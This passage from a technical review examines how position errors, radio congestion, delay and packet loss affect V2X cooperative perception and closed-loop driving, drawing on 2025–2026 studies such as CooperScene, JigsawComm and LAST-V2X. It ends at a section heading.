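Bauder and colleagues tested only one maker's cars, in dry weather and with a clear view of the sky, so errors in city streets are probably larger. Newer cars may be more accurate. When stationary, the ID.4 was accurate to within centimetres while the older Golf was off by about 1.6 metres, but at constant speed both had median longitudinal errors of over 2 metres. The Modena data are more recent but can't show whether accuracy has improved, because Iandolo and colleagues had no reference measurements.

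Researchers who feed V2X data to neural networks still treat position errors as a central problem. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes these errors as "meter-level and time-varying". In *CoMET* (2026), which covers detections from roadside units, a drifting position error did more harm than the age of the messages.

### Crowded channels

If every car had V2X, their transmissions might interfere with each other. To limit this, ETSI allows a car on a crowded channel to raise its minimum interval between messages from 100 milliseconds to as much as one second. At a one-second interval, a car travelling at 50 km/h would move 13.9 metres between messages, even if none were lost.

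Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, examined how often this would be necessary. They took vehicle movements from drone recordings of 110,516 vehicles at six motorway sites near Cologne and 8,233 at four urban intersections in Germany, then simulated a Wi-Fi-based radio in every vehicle that wasn't parked.

Channel load was low. The channel busy ratio, the share of time that a radio senses other transmissions, averaged well below 0.1 at every site. In the busiest recordings, it peaked at about 0.08 on the motorway and 0.02 at an intersection. Congestion control almost never held back a transmission, but receivers at intersections discarded about 3% of messages during short bursts.

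Many earlier studies used synthetic traffic, in which a simulator generates vehicles from assumed demand and can keep a road full for as long as the researcher wants. In the drone recordings, dense groups of vehicles soon dispersed, reducing the channel load. Arockiasamy and Vinel therefore suggest that synthetic traffic may overstate congestion. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running synthetic traffic through the same simulation.

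Bauder and colleagues' figures may be too low. The motorway recordings cover only about 420 metres of road, and a real radio would also pick up vehicles beyond both ends. The simulated messages were 85 or 285 bytes long, whereas an earlier industry survey they cite found an average of about 350 bytes.

A rough calculation gives a higher load for a full motorway. Suppose a radio can sense vehicles along one kilometre of a six-lane road, with 20 vehicles per lane at 100 km/h. If each of the 120 vehicles sends five 350-byte messages a second, the total is 1.7 megabits per second, or 28% of a 6-megabit channel. That is over three times the highest load in the study, but most of the channel is still free. Shared-detection messages would use some of the remaining capacity, and the features that some neural networks exchange would need far more.

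Distance was a bigger problem than congestion. On the motorway, vehicles sent a message every 0.17 to 0.19 seconds, but receivers more than 200 metres away got one only every 0.8 to 1.0 seconds, so about four in five messages must have been lost. This seems inconsistent with the overall delivery rate of nearly 100% that Arockiasamy and Vinel report for the same sites.

At intersections, vehicles 50 to 150 metres apart received a message from each other every 0.43 to 0.68 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 6 to 9 metres in that time. The 50 to 150 metre range matters for many crossing warnings, since two cars each 40 metres from a right-angled crossing are 57 metres apart.

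### Which faults cause collisions

A late or inaccurate message is dangerous only if it changes what the car or driver does. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a driving simulator with six V2X applications. One warns against running a red light, and another recommends a speed for reaching traffic lights on green. The other four concern crossing vehicles, oncoming vehicles during a left turn, slow or stopped vehicles ahead, and hard braking further ahead.

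A large language model turned plain descriptions of traffic situations into simulated scenes. In each scene, one car acted on the messages it received. A copy with no physical presence followed the same route with the same software but had perfect information. The researchers blamed communication for the first car's collision or red-light entry only if the copy did not fail too. This comparison matters because some scenes are so dangerous that a car would crash even with perfect information.

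They injected seven kinds of fault:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Does the message's age reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Several messages in a row disappear | Yes |
| Burst loss | Losses come in clusters | Yes |
| Delay | Messages arrive late | Yes |
| Wrong time stamp | Messages seem older or newer than they are | No |
| Frozen content | New messages repeat old values | No |
| Wrong lane assignment | The map links a lane to another lane's traffic light | No |
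| Wrong position | A vehicle reports itself in the wrong place | No |

Only seven of the first 50 scenes produced a failure caused by communication. Most lost, delayed or outdated messages did no harm, because the software detected that its data were too old and switched to a safe response. Incorrect data that seemed current were more likely to change how the car drove. In one scene, the traffic-light message still showed green after the light had turned red, so the car entered the intersection, while a copy of the car with perfect information stopped.

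Timing mattered as much as the type of fault. In an earlier version of that scene, the freeze began after the car had decided to stop and did no harm. A freeze that begins when the light turns red is usually harmless too, because the message stays on yellow.

Wu and colleagues next adjusted the 43 harmless scenes to try to make them fail, for example by changing the timing of a fault or the speed of a vehicle. This raised the number of failures from 7 to 32 out of 50. They were searching for failures, and most of the search ran on a simplified substitute for the full simulator, so the result should not be read as a failure rate of 64%. Of the 112 scenes run in the full simulator, 60 included at least one decision based on incorrect information, but only one ended in a failure caused by communication. However, 100 of the 112 scenes had no injected faults.

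The faults could also be much larger than the errors in real cars. For instance, the search could shift a vehicle's reported position by up to 40 metres, while Bauder and colleagues measured median errors of about 2 metres. The results are therefore better evidence of which faults are dangerous than of how often they occur. They also suggest that a deliberate attacker would send false data with a current time stamp.

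The finding that old data are mostly harmless depends on the simulated car detecting that its traffic-light data are out of date and stopping before the intersection. A system that can only warn the driver cannot stop the car. If it gives no warning because its data are too old, the driver may assume that the road is clear.

European cars would also exceed the simulation's age limits after fewer lost messages. The software accepts status messages up to 0.5 seconds old for crossing and oncoming vehicles, and up to 0.3 seconds old for vehicles ahead. The simulated vehicles send ten messages a second, so their data exceeds either limit only after several losses in a row. A European car at a steady 50 km/h sends a message every 0.3 seconds, so a single loss can leave the receiver with data 0.6 seconds old.

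Some of the worst results came from scenes with no injected fault, where the information never reached the car that needed it. In one, the first of three cars braked hard while out of the third car's radio range, and the second car blocked the third's view. When the second car relayed the warning, the third braked 1.5 seconds after the first and avoided a collision in all ten runs. When the second car had V2X but did not relay the warning, the third took 3.5 seconds to brake and crashed in seven of ten runs. When the second car had no V2X, the third crashed in nine of ten. Because ETSI doesn't allow cars to forward status messages, a European car would have to relay this information as an event warning.

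## Whether cooperative perception works over real radio links

The features that neural networks exchange in cooperative perception can take up several megabytes, compared with a few hundred bytes for a status message, and a lidar produces a new set ten times a second. For years, researchers mostly tested these networks as if the radio could deliver everything instantly. A public dataset combining sensor recordings with measurements from real C-V2X radios appeared only in June 2026, and most methods do far worse on it once the radio is taken into account.

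### From lidar points to a shared detection

Most of the methods below use intermediate fusion. Suppose a lorry's lidar can see a car that the ego vehicle cannot. The procedure, broadly as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CoST*, describe it, is as follows:

1. The two vehicles exchange their positions and orientations.
2. The lorry's neural network encodes its lidar points as a grid of features over the ground.
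3. The lorry compresses the grid. It can use fewer bits per number, keep only some cells, or replace a cell's numbers with a short index into a table that both vehicles hold.
4. The lorry's radio splits the result into packets and transmits them.
5. The ego vehicle shifts and rotates the received grid to match its own. Some methods also move the features forward to where the objects should be by now.
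6. The ego vehicle's network combines the two grids, for example by keeping the larger value at each point.
7. The last layers of the network turn the combined grid into boxes with confidence values, and the software removes duplicates.

Every step takes time, but with large messages most of the delay comes from step 4:

transmission time = 8 × bytes / (bits per second)

For example, *Assemble the Puzzle* (Wang, Waqar and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 100 by 352 cells with 64 two-byte numbers in each, which comes to 4.5 megabytes. Sending this grid at 1.6 megabits per second (Mbit/s) takes 22.5 seconds. The same link can carry only 20 kilobytes between one lidar sweep and the next.

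Step 5 depends on accurate positions. On another dataset, V2X-Real, Wang and colleagues added random errors of about 1 metre and 1 degree to the cars' reported poses. The average precision (AP) of their method fell from 0.66 to 0.46, below the 0.52 that a car achieves on its own. They recovered almost all of the loss by shifting the received data until it matched the ego vehicle's own.

### Three cars, a roadside unit and commercial radios

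For *COOPERSCENE*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) equipped three cars and one roadside unit with lidar and off-the-shelf 4G-based C-V2X radios. Of the 24 scenes they recorded, 16 were at intersections, four at motorway ramps and four in car parks. The cars drove through ordinary traffic on routes planned to bring them to the same place at the same time. Their CooperScene dataset has 59,000 lidar frames and 344,000 labelled boxes.

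The team retrained six cooperative detectors on these recordings. V2VNet, V2X-ViT, V2VAM and CoBEVT make little effort to save bandwidth, while ERMVP and CoSDH are designed to do so. The team scored each detector once as if all features arrived instantly, and once with the features as late as the C-V2X link would make them. These are the AP scores at 50% overlap when the ego vehicle receives data from all three other participants:

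| Method | Data per frame | Time to send | AP, unlimited network | AP, C-V2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| V2VAM | 1.3 MB | 11.3 s | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 MB | 10.0 s | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| One car alone | none | none | 0.18–0.24 | 0.18–0.24 |

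Wu, Mo and colleagues put the loss at up to 49%. They seem to mean percentage points, since V2VNet's score at 30% overlap falls from 0.81 to 0.32, a drop of 49 points, or 60%. At 50% overlap, it drops by 52 points.

The ranking of the six methods also changes. ERMVP scores highest and CoSDH lowest on an unlimited network, but CoSDH scores highest over C-V2X.

The contrast between V2VNet and CoSDH is clearest with a single sender. V2VNet needs 10 megabytes per frame, which took about 64 seconds to send. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 900 metres in that time. CoSDH needs 59.5 kilobytes:

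59,500 × 8 / 1,600,000 = 0.30 seconds

In 0.30 seconds, the same car moves about 4 metres.

Each extra sender adds a viewpoint, which should help, but all senders share the channel. Going from only the roadside unit to all three senders raises V2VNet's score from 0.42 to 0.75 on an unlimited network but lowers it from 0.33 to 0.23 over C-V2X. CoSDH's score over C-V2X still rises from 0.43 to 0.61 with the extra senders, even though the delay triples.

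The C-V2X results may overstate how well cooperation works. The delays for CoSDH and ERMVP exactly equal their message sizes divided by 1.6 Mbit/s, so the team apparently calculated the delays from a constant rate. According to Wang and colleagues, the throughput recorded in the dataset averages only 0.71 Mbit/s per link. At that rate, CoSDH's 59.5-kilobyte message would take 0.67 seconds to send, and the car would move more than 9 metres in that time.

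The single-car baseline is also weak. The project's website, UC Riverside's *CooperScene*, lists a different detector that scores 0.38 with one car's lidar, and Wang and colleagues get 0.41. Compared with these scores, cooperation over C-V2X still helps, but the gain is much smaller than in the table.

The positions, however, were much more accurate than ordinary cars can provide. The team aligned the vehicles' lidar data to within about 0.2 metres, whereas Bauder and colleagues measured position errors of around 2 metres in production cars. CooperScene also labels only cars so far, so its scores don't measure how well these methods detect a pedestrian behind a van.

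### Packet loss

Detection suffered even when the data should have fitted within the link's capacity. In this further test, Wu, Mo and colleagues sent only a thinned set of lidar points from inside the labelled boxes. They report 38% packet loss, 31 milliseconds of latency and a throughput of 0.72 Mbit/s. The latency would be acceptable for most warnings, but the packet loss is severe.

In the dataset's network measurements, each radio tried to send 5 Mbit/s, far more than got through. If the 38% loss comes from those measurements, a system that sends much less might lose fewer packets, though it is hard to tell how many fewer.

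An earlier test had much better results: Cui, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *COOPERNAUT*, mounted three C-V2X radios on moving vehicles and measured a maximum of 7.2 Mbit/s with under 5% loss. The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Four radios at 1.6 Mbit/s would use 6.4 Mbit/s in total, so the 2022 figure could be roughly the capacity of the whole channel, and the 2026 figure could be each sender's share.

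Perception data also shares the channel with status messages. *SEE-V2X* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recorded four participants at a busy intersection. Each sent 4,000 bytes of perception data every 20 milliseconds and a 128-byte status message every 100 milliseconds, so perception data made up more than 99% of the bytes.

### Why a tenth of a second matters

Even a short delay can spoil a detection. Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long and the system draws a perfect box around its old position. Once the car has moved a distance s, the overlap used to calculate AP is

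(4.5 − s) / (4.5 + s)

The overlap falls below 50% when s exceeds 1.5 metres, which a car travels in 0.11 seconds at 50 km/h. It falls below 70% when s exceeds 0.8 metres, which takes 0.06 seconds. The ego vehicle's lidar can correct the box unless the car is hidden from it.

Measurements fit this calculation. *Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) replayed CoSDH on part of CooperScene with different delays. At 70% overlap, a one-frame delay (0.1 seconds) caused about half as much loss as an eight-frame delay.

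In one example, a car moved 5.6 metres in the 0.8 seconds before its features were used. The system missed the car and reported a "ghost" at its old position. Over 3,936 test frames, false detections at places a vehicle had just left rose from 467 with no delay to 9,899 (about 2.5 per frame) with an eight-frame delay.

Some methods keep a score above 0.5 with data that is ten seconds old, probably in part because 72% of the labelled vehicles in Yang and colleagues' test scenes were nearly stationary. Old data about a parked car is still correct, so AP understates the harm to detections of moving cars.

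### Sending two kilobytes instead of two hundred

The obvious response is to send less data. Wang and colleagues have gone furthest with JigsawComm, which needs about 2 kilobytes per vehicle per frame. It is based on the observation that several vehicles often see the same car, so most of what they send is redundant. Usually, each vehicle sends only the cells where its own detector is most confident, but then they all send data about the same easily detected car.

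JigsawComm instead estimates how much each cell would add to what the others send. To train this estimate, Wang and colleagues ran the cooperative detector with all senders, removed one sender and measured how much the output changed in each cell. A small network then learned to predict that change from the sender's own data. On the road, the method would work like this:

1. Each vehicle scores its cells and picks the best 1%.
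2. It broadcasts those scores with its pose and a list of the boxes that its own detector has found.
3. Every vehicle ranks the senders for each cell. They all apply the same rule to the same scores, so they reach the same schedule without a coordinator.
4. A vehicle transmits a cell's features only if it ranks first or second for that cell. It sends 36 bits per cell instead of 1,024, using a shared table.
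5. The receiver combines the features, detects objects and merges the result with the box lists. Where several boxes overlap, it moves the final box to their average centre, weighted by confidence.

A second view is worth sending because it may show another side of the car, but Wang and colleagues found that a third view rarely adds anything.

They then replayed JigsawComm and seven other methods through the network measurements from CooperScene. The table includes CoBEVFlow, which estimates how objects move and shifts late-arriving features forward, and InfoCom, which compresses features very heavily. All scores are AP at 50% overlap.

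| Method | Data per vehicle per frame | Ideal link | Constant 1.6 Mbit/s | Measured throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 4,506 kB | 0.707 | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| CoSDH | 178 kB | 0.763 | 0.597 | 0.548 |
| CoBEVFlow | 171 kB | 0.727 | 0.666 | 0.579 |
| InfoCom | 7.2 kB | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.552 |
| JigsawComm | 2.1 kB | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.745 |
| One car alone | none | 0.407 | 0.407 | 0.407 |

The message sizes differ from those in the first table because Wang and colleagues retrained the methods and counted bytes differently. V2X-ViT scores better on the worse link, the one with measured throughput, because most of its huge messages fail to arrive and the car falls back on its own sensors. At a constant rate, it combines the ego vehicle's view with features about 22 seconds old, which gives worse results than using no shared data.

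Wang and colleagues estimated that the method takes 45 milliseconds from lidar capture to combined detection, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 0.6 metres. About 34 milliseconds of this is computation, which they timed on an Nvidia computer designed for vehicles. They calculated the rest by replaying both broadcasts at 1.6 Mbit/s. This is good evidence that the method is fast enough, but nobody has timed it between moving cars with live radios.

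When Wang and colleagues dropped 30% of the feature packets, average precision (AP) fell only from 0.798 to 0.792, but they assumed that all the scores and box lists still arrived. With features alone, the same loss cut AP from 0.738 to 0.641. A real radio would also lose some of the box lists, so the true effect probably lies between these two drops.

Even over an ideal link, where nothing is lost, the box lists alone reach an AP of 0.733 and take up just 0.2 kilobytes. Adding features raises the AP by only 0.065. Sharing only box lists is late fusion, and their content is close to that of the shared-detection messages that ETSI has already standardised. A carmaker could therefore get most of the benefit without persuading its competitors to adopt a common neural network.

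Agreeing on a shared neural network would be hard. On V2X-Real, Wang and colleagues gave every vehicle a different encoder that used both lidar and cameras, and trained the encoders to produce compatible features. The method still did slightly worse than a single car using only its own sensors until they also retrained the part that scores the cells.

At ten frames a second, a car sending 2-kilobyte messages needs 166 kilobits per second, so 36 cars would fill a 6 Mbit/s channel and leave no room for status messages. But JigsawComm can send 0.1% of the cells instead of 1% with almost no loss in accuracy (AP is still 0.794). Its messages then shrink to 0.4 kilobytes, so more than 180 cars could fit in the channel.

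### Sending only what has changed

Yang and colleagues instead have each sender keep an exact copy of the features the receiver holds, compare it with what the sender's own lidar now detects, and send only the cells that differ most. When they added these updates to CoSDH's late messages, the updates used 6% as much data as the full messages and recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to delay. Choosing cells by detection confidence recovered less than 5%, because a confident detection is often a stopped car whose correct position the receiver already has.

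In a version that sends less data, the sender transmits a full message only once every ten frames. Between full messages, it can send instructions to clear a cell or fill it with a prediction that both vehicles compute. The sender first checks each prediction against its own lidar. This version cut false detections at vacated places from 9,899 to 664.

The idea is promising, but these results are further from practical use than JigsawComm's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CoSDH's decoder needs the cells around each updated cell. Sending those surrounding cells too would make the updates in the 80% result about six times larger, too large to arrive within one frame. Their software also takes 126 milliseconds to choose the cells for the economical version, which is longer than the interval between frames.

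The sender also needs an accurate record of what the receiver has received. Receivers normally don't confirm V2X broadcasts, so a lost packet could leave the two copies different without the sender detecting it. With 20% of packets lost, the simple updates still recovered over 60% of the accuracy, but Yang and colleagues did not test the economical version with losses. The sender must also keep a separate copy for each receiver, whereas one JigsawComm broadcast serves all receivers in range.

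### Finished detections over a lossy link

If box lists provide most of the benefit, it matters how much packet loss degrades them. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, simulated this on a five-kilometre motorway where half of the vehicles shared their detections over C-V2X. They measured the share of surrounding vehicles that the ego vehicle could locate to within 5 metres.

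Using only its own sensors, the ego vehicle correctly located about 71% of vehicles within 50 metres, and a smaller share further away. With perfect sharing, it correctly located about 98% at any distance. At 500 metres, only 35% of messages arrived, but the share of vehicles located correctly fell by just 8% or so. On average, 3.4 vehicles reported each object, so one lost message seldom mattered. This redundancy would mostly disappear with as few V2X-equipped vehicles as there are on the road today.

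Inaccurate detections did more harm than lost packets. When the simulated sensors had large position errors, the share fell from 98% to about 75%. Merging reports also produced ghost vehicles, because two reports of one car can disagree so much that the software treats them as two cars.

### What results from ideal links are still worth

Much of the published evidence for cooperative perception comes from datasets with no measured radio link. Tang and colleagues report typical gains with CoST, a cooperative perception method. On V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by two real cars, CoST raised average precision (AP) at 50% overlap from 0.42 for a single car to 0.71, and from 0.09 to 0.52 at long range. On V2XSet, a simulated dataset, AP rose from 0.61 to 0.92.

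These gains are still evidence that other vehicles' sensors capture information that the ego vehicle lacks, especially about distant objects, but they are not a forecast of what a car would gain on the road. CoST is designed to save bandwidth by concentrating on objects that have moved, but Wang and colleagues put its message size at 4.5 megabytes, which would take more than 20 seconds to send.

The older results may also have understated how well sharing finished detections (late fusion) works. In Tang and colleagues' tables, late fusion achieves less than half of CoST's improvement over a single car, on both V2V4Real and V2XSet. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it achieves over 80% of JigsawComm's improvement, on both CooperScene and V2X-Real. Better single-car detectors may explain part of this difference. When detected boxes must overlap the true ones by 70%, adding features barely raises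 the late-fusion score on CooperScene (from 0.479 to 0.487) but clearly raises it on V2X-Real (from 0.473 to 0.544).

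## When shared sensing makes a car drive worse

The CooperScene scores measure how much late data harms detection, but not how much it harms driving. Researchers study the effect on driving with closed-loop tests, in which driving software uses the detector's output to steer and brake a simulated car.

### Six kinds of error

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, compared what a car detects on its own with what it detects after combining its data with other senders' data. They call an error misleading if cooperation spoils something the car had right, and miscorrected if cooperation fails to fix something the car had wrong. Either way, the system can miss an object, misplace it or invent it:

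| Object | Misleading: the car alone was right | Miscorrected: the car alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The car's lidar detects a cyclist, but the combined result leaves the cyclist out | A van hides a pedestrian, and the roadside unit's data arrive too late to reveal them |
| Misplaced | The car locates an oncoming motorcycle correctly, but a pose error moves it into the next lane | The car puts a distant lorry half a length too far back, and the combined box is no better |
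| Invented | The car detects an empty lane, but old data put a vehicle there that has already left | The car mistakes a bush for a pedestrian, and the combined result keeps the pedestrian |

Guo and colleagues count a detection as correct only if it overlaps the real object by at least 50%. They count the object as misplaced if the overlap is smaller and as missed if there is none. One late detection can therefore count as two errors: a nonexistent object at the car's old position and a missed object at its new one.

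A car that ignored shared data would avoid every misleading error but none of the miscorrected ones, which were far more common in Guo and colleagues' driving tests. V2X-ViT, one of the feature-sharing networks they tested, averaged about 173 miscorrected errors and 31 misleading ones in the last ten seconds of routes that ended in a violation. When the researchers delayed the shared data, misleading errors roughly doubled to 65, while miscorrected errors hardly changed (177).

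### Nineteen simulated routes

For these tests, Guo and colleagues connected four fusion systems to driving software in the CARLA driving simulator. The ego vehicle always had a roadside unit nearby, because the simulation placed a new one 12 metres ahead of it every five seconds. The researchers started with 32 routes and kept only those that the software could drive without a violation when it had perfect perception. They then delayed the shared data by 0.5 to 1 second, or added pose errors of up to 0.6 metres along each axis and 0.6 degrees of rotation.

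The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that completes 90% of a route and has one collision, which carries a penalty factor of 0.6, scores 54. The collision rate is the share of routes with at least one collision. Without shared sensing, the car collided on 36.8% of routes. With V2X-ViT it collided on 26.3%, but when the shared data was delayed it collided on 42.1%.

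Guo and colleagues don't state how many routes they kept, but 19 is the only number up to 32 that fits these percentages, which makes them 7, 5 and 8 routes. The table gives driving scores, with the number of routes with collisions in brackets:

| System | No fault | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 77.1 (5) | 72.9 (6) | 64.2 (8) |
| Late fusion | 78.9 (5) | 71.2 (7) | 74.3 (6) |
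| F-Cooper (features) | 75.9 (6) | 71.2 (6) | 62.5 (8) |
| V2X-ViT (features) | 81.0 (5) | 65.1 (8) | 77.2 (5) |
| Car alone | 69.1 (7) | 69.1 (7) | 69.1 (7) |

Delay did the most harm to V2X-ViT and late fusion, while pose errors did the most harm to early fusion and F-Cooper. A carmaker therefore can't test only one fault and assume that the other will matter less.

The evidence that faulty cooperation is worse than none is weak, because cars with faulty cooperation collided on at most one more route than the car driving alone. Even the rise from 5 to 8 when V2X-ViT was subject to delay could be due to chance. If delay caused three new collisions and prevented none, the clearest pattern these totals allow, a standard paired test would still give a p-value of 0.25.

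The four systems' mean score falls from 78.2 without faults to 70.1 with delay and 69.6 with pose errors, compared with 69.1 for the car alone. Collision rates follow the same pattern. On average, the faults cancelled the benefit of cooperation but didn't make the car clearly worse than it was alone.

How realistic the faults are depends on the system. A delay of 0.5 to 1 second is long for sending a short list of detected objects, but V2X-ViT's uncompressed features would take ten seconds to send over the C-V2X link in the previous section. The pose errors are small compared with the 2-metre errors that Bauder and colleagues measured in production cars. Installers can survey the position of a fixed roadside unit accurately, but the ego vehicle also needs an accurate estimate of its own position to use the data.

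Guo and colleagues illustrate each fault with a crash. In one, a car approaches from far away and crosses a junction. The ego vehicle slows down if the data is timely, but if the data is delayed, it fails to detect the car and hits it. In the other, a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, and a pose error puts the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the ego vehicle brakes too late. The researchers classify this error as misleading, which by their definition means that the car's own sensors had already located the pedestrian correctly and the shared data made the result wrong.

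They also used a regression to find which errors went with violations, which include leaving the road and failing to finish as well as collisions. With pose errors, each extra misleading misplaced object raised the odds of a violation by 16.9%. With delay, each extra miscorrected miss raised them by only 1.5%. That sounds negligible, but such errors come in dozens. With delayed data, V2X-ViT averaged 59 more of them on routes with a violation than on routes without one, and

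1.015⁵⁹ ≈ 2.4

so the odds would more than double. However, a busy junction has more objects to miss and more vehicles to hit, so errors and violations could rise together even if neither caused the other. Without faults, only one of the six error types was significant (p = 0.047), and six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Worse without any fault

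Shared data can also make a car drive worse even when they arrive on time and in the right place. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested several published systems on 85 simulated routes with ideal communication. A car using the driving software of CoDriving, a cooperative system, scored 55.8 without shared data. Two fusion methods scored lower, V2X-ViT with 52.0 and F-Cooper with 50.8, while late fusion scored 63.2. Li and colleagues ran each method only once, and gaps of four or five points could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. But V2X-ViT was the best system in Guo and colleagues' fault-free test, so its benefit depends on the routes and the driving software.

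*Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024), which also introduced the simulation platform that Guo and colleagues used, had reported a much larger advantage from cooperation. In its developers' tests, CoDriving scored 77.2 with cooperation and 33.8 without. In Li and colleagues' independent rerun on a different set of routes, it scored 59.1 with cooperation, only 3.3 points more than without it.

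Better detection doesn't necessarily improve driving, either. In the developers' own tests, V2X-ViT raised AP for vehicles at 50% overlap from 0.84 to 0.91, but collisions with vehicles rose from 1.71 to 4.05 per kilometre. The car also drove about 20% faster with V2X-ViT, which may explain part of the increase. *MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperative systems generally did better than single cars in a benchmark of 225 closed-loop scenarios, but that better perception did not always lead to better planning.

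Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the problem to the training data. Driving networks usually learn by imitating an expert driver, so they need examples in which the expert reacts to something that only another sender can detect, but such examples are very rare. In the training data for CoDriving's platform, 97.7% of the 7,158 causes of braking were visible to the ego vehicle, and none was a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could see. The network gets shared data in every frame but almost no examples of when that data should change its decision.

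Sharing sensor data can even make detection worse. Tang and colleagues tested fusion on DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads by a car and roadside sensors. When predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least 70%, the car alone had an average precision (AP) of 0.466, compared with 0.434 for early fusion and 0.403 for late fusion. Distance explains much of the drop. Late fusion raised AP for distant objects from 0.316 to 0.360 but lowered it for nearby ones from 0.609 to 0.473. The car measures nearby objects well by itself, so combining its boxes with less accurate ones from the roadside mostly adds error. At 50% overlap, both methods beat the car alone, which suggests that sharing found more objects but located them less precisely.

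Whether sharing helps also depends on the type of sensor. Guo and colleagues found that cooperation among a mix of lidar and camera users performed better than a lone car with cameras but, with some networks, worse than a lone car with lidar.

### When the picture is too old

Guo and colleagues chose delays at random within a range. In *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Landle, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) instead varied the delay to find where driving starts to fail. In their design, a server near a junction merges features from a roadside unit and nearby cars, then sends the same picture of the junction to every car.

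They simulated an ego vehicle turning left across the path of a car travelling at 13 m/s with a distracted driver. A run counted as a success only if the ego vehicle avoided a collision, did not brake for an object that wasn't there and kept to at least 60% of its target speed. When detections were perfect and only the delay varied, almost every run succeeded with data up to 280 milliseconds old. About half succeeded at 320 milliseconds, and none succeeded above 380.

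The researchers then used real detection software and 12 cooperating cars. When the server merged data from all of them, the shared picture was about 350 milliseconds old on arrival, and only 2 of 10 runs succeeded even though nothing blocked the ego vehicle's view. The ego vehicle's own sensors could have supplied a more recent position for the oncoming car. But Landle and colleagues did not test a car using only its own sensors, so we can't tell from this experiment how much worse the shared picture made the driving.

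Using fewer senders solved most of the problem. When the server merged data only from the cars that added most to the roadside unit's view, the data were 120 to 150 milliseconds old and at least 9 of 10 runs succeeded, with or without obstructions. Late fusion was also fast enough, but it succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs when parked vehicles hid the other car, because no single sender had detected that car with confidence.

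The 280-millisecond limit applies to this manoeuvre at city speeds. Landle and colleagues calculate that at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h), the same margin would require data no more than about 143 milliseconds old.

### Correcting for delay and position

The simplest remedy for delay is to estimate each object's current position from its last measured motion, as a receiver can do with status messages. This fails for a pedestrian who was standing still when the sensor detected them and has since stepped into the road. It also misses any vehicle that came into view after the sender's last measurement.

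Pose correction relies on objects that both the ego vehicle and the sender detect. If the roadside unit reports five parked cars, each 1 metre to the left of where the ego vehicle's lidar finds it, the software can shift everything from that sender 1 metre to the right. This also corrects the position of any pedestrian that only the roadside unit detects. An empty road may have no shared objects to match.

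Delay and pose error can look alike, because either a pose error or a tenth of a second's delay at 50 km/h could put a box 1.4 metres out of place. A method that corrects for only one may therefore make the other worse. *CoAnchor* (2026) corrects both together, using detected objects as reference points. It was tested with combined faults, such as a 200-millisecond delay with pose noise of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, which is more realistic than testing one fault at a time. However, the tests measured detection, not driving.

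The same is true of *CoLC* (2026), in which senders transmit selected lidar points and the receiver's network fills in the rest. Its detection scores were higher than those of a car without shared data at every pose error tested (up to 1 metre) and every delay tested (up to 500 milliseconds). This is encouraging, but V2X-ViT also had better detection scores than a lone car in the tests where it hit more vehicles.

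CoDriving is one of the few systems tested in closed loop with both delay and pose error. *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* reports that it outscored the same car without cooperation at delays of up to 600 milliseconds, while the other fusion methods fell to the lone car's level. At the largest pose error tested, 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, CoDriving still scored 47% higher than the lone car. But these comparisons use the lone car that scored only 33.8. If the true benefit of cooperation is nearer the 3.3 points in Li and colleagues' rerun, a much smaller fault could erase it.

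### Weighting senders by uncertainty

Another remedy is to give less weight to doubtful data. If two sources have independent errors, the best weight for each is proportional to

1 / (typical error)²

Suppose the ego vehicle locates a cyclist to within 0.3 metres, and a roadside unit reports the same cyclist 2 metres away from that position. If the roadside unit reports a typical error of 2 metres, its measurement gets about 2% of the weight and the combined position moves by 4 centimetres. If it reports an error of 0.3 metres, both measurements get equal weight and the combined position moves by 1 metre.

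Weighting reports by their stated errors works only if those errors are stated accurately, and the production cars that Bauder and colleagues tested left most of their accuracy fields empty. Weighting also can't help much when only one sender detects a pedestrian, because there is no other report to compare. Agreement between senders is weak evidence if they all run the same software. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that identical detectors with similar viewpoints can all miss the same object.

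A neural network can also learn the weights. *Defer to Plan* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the ego vehicle's data and the roadside data separate until it plans a path, when the planner weights each source. The system scored 79.7 in a closed-loop test without faults, compared with 77.2 for CoDriving. The researchers conclude that it relies less on roadside data when those data are late or misaligned.

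However, they tested those faults only in open loop, by measuring how far the planned path was from an expert's path. A 600-millisecond delay increased the average distance from 0.599 to 0.613 metres, or by 1.4 centimetres. Both this increase and the benefit of cooperation seem negligible on this measure. CoDriving's developers reported 0.619 metres with shared data and 0.636 without. In *Defer to Plan*, the same delay brought CoDriving to 0.635, almost the same as without cooperation. The measure also averages over thousands of ordinary moments, so it can obscure the few in which the car needed to brake.

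### Falling back on the car's own sensors

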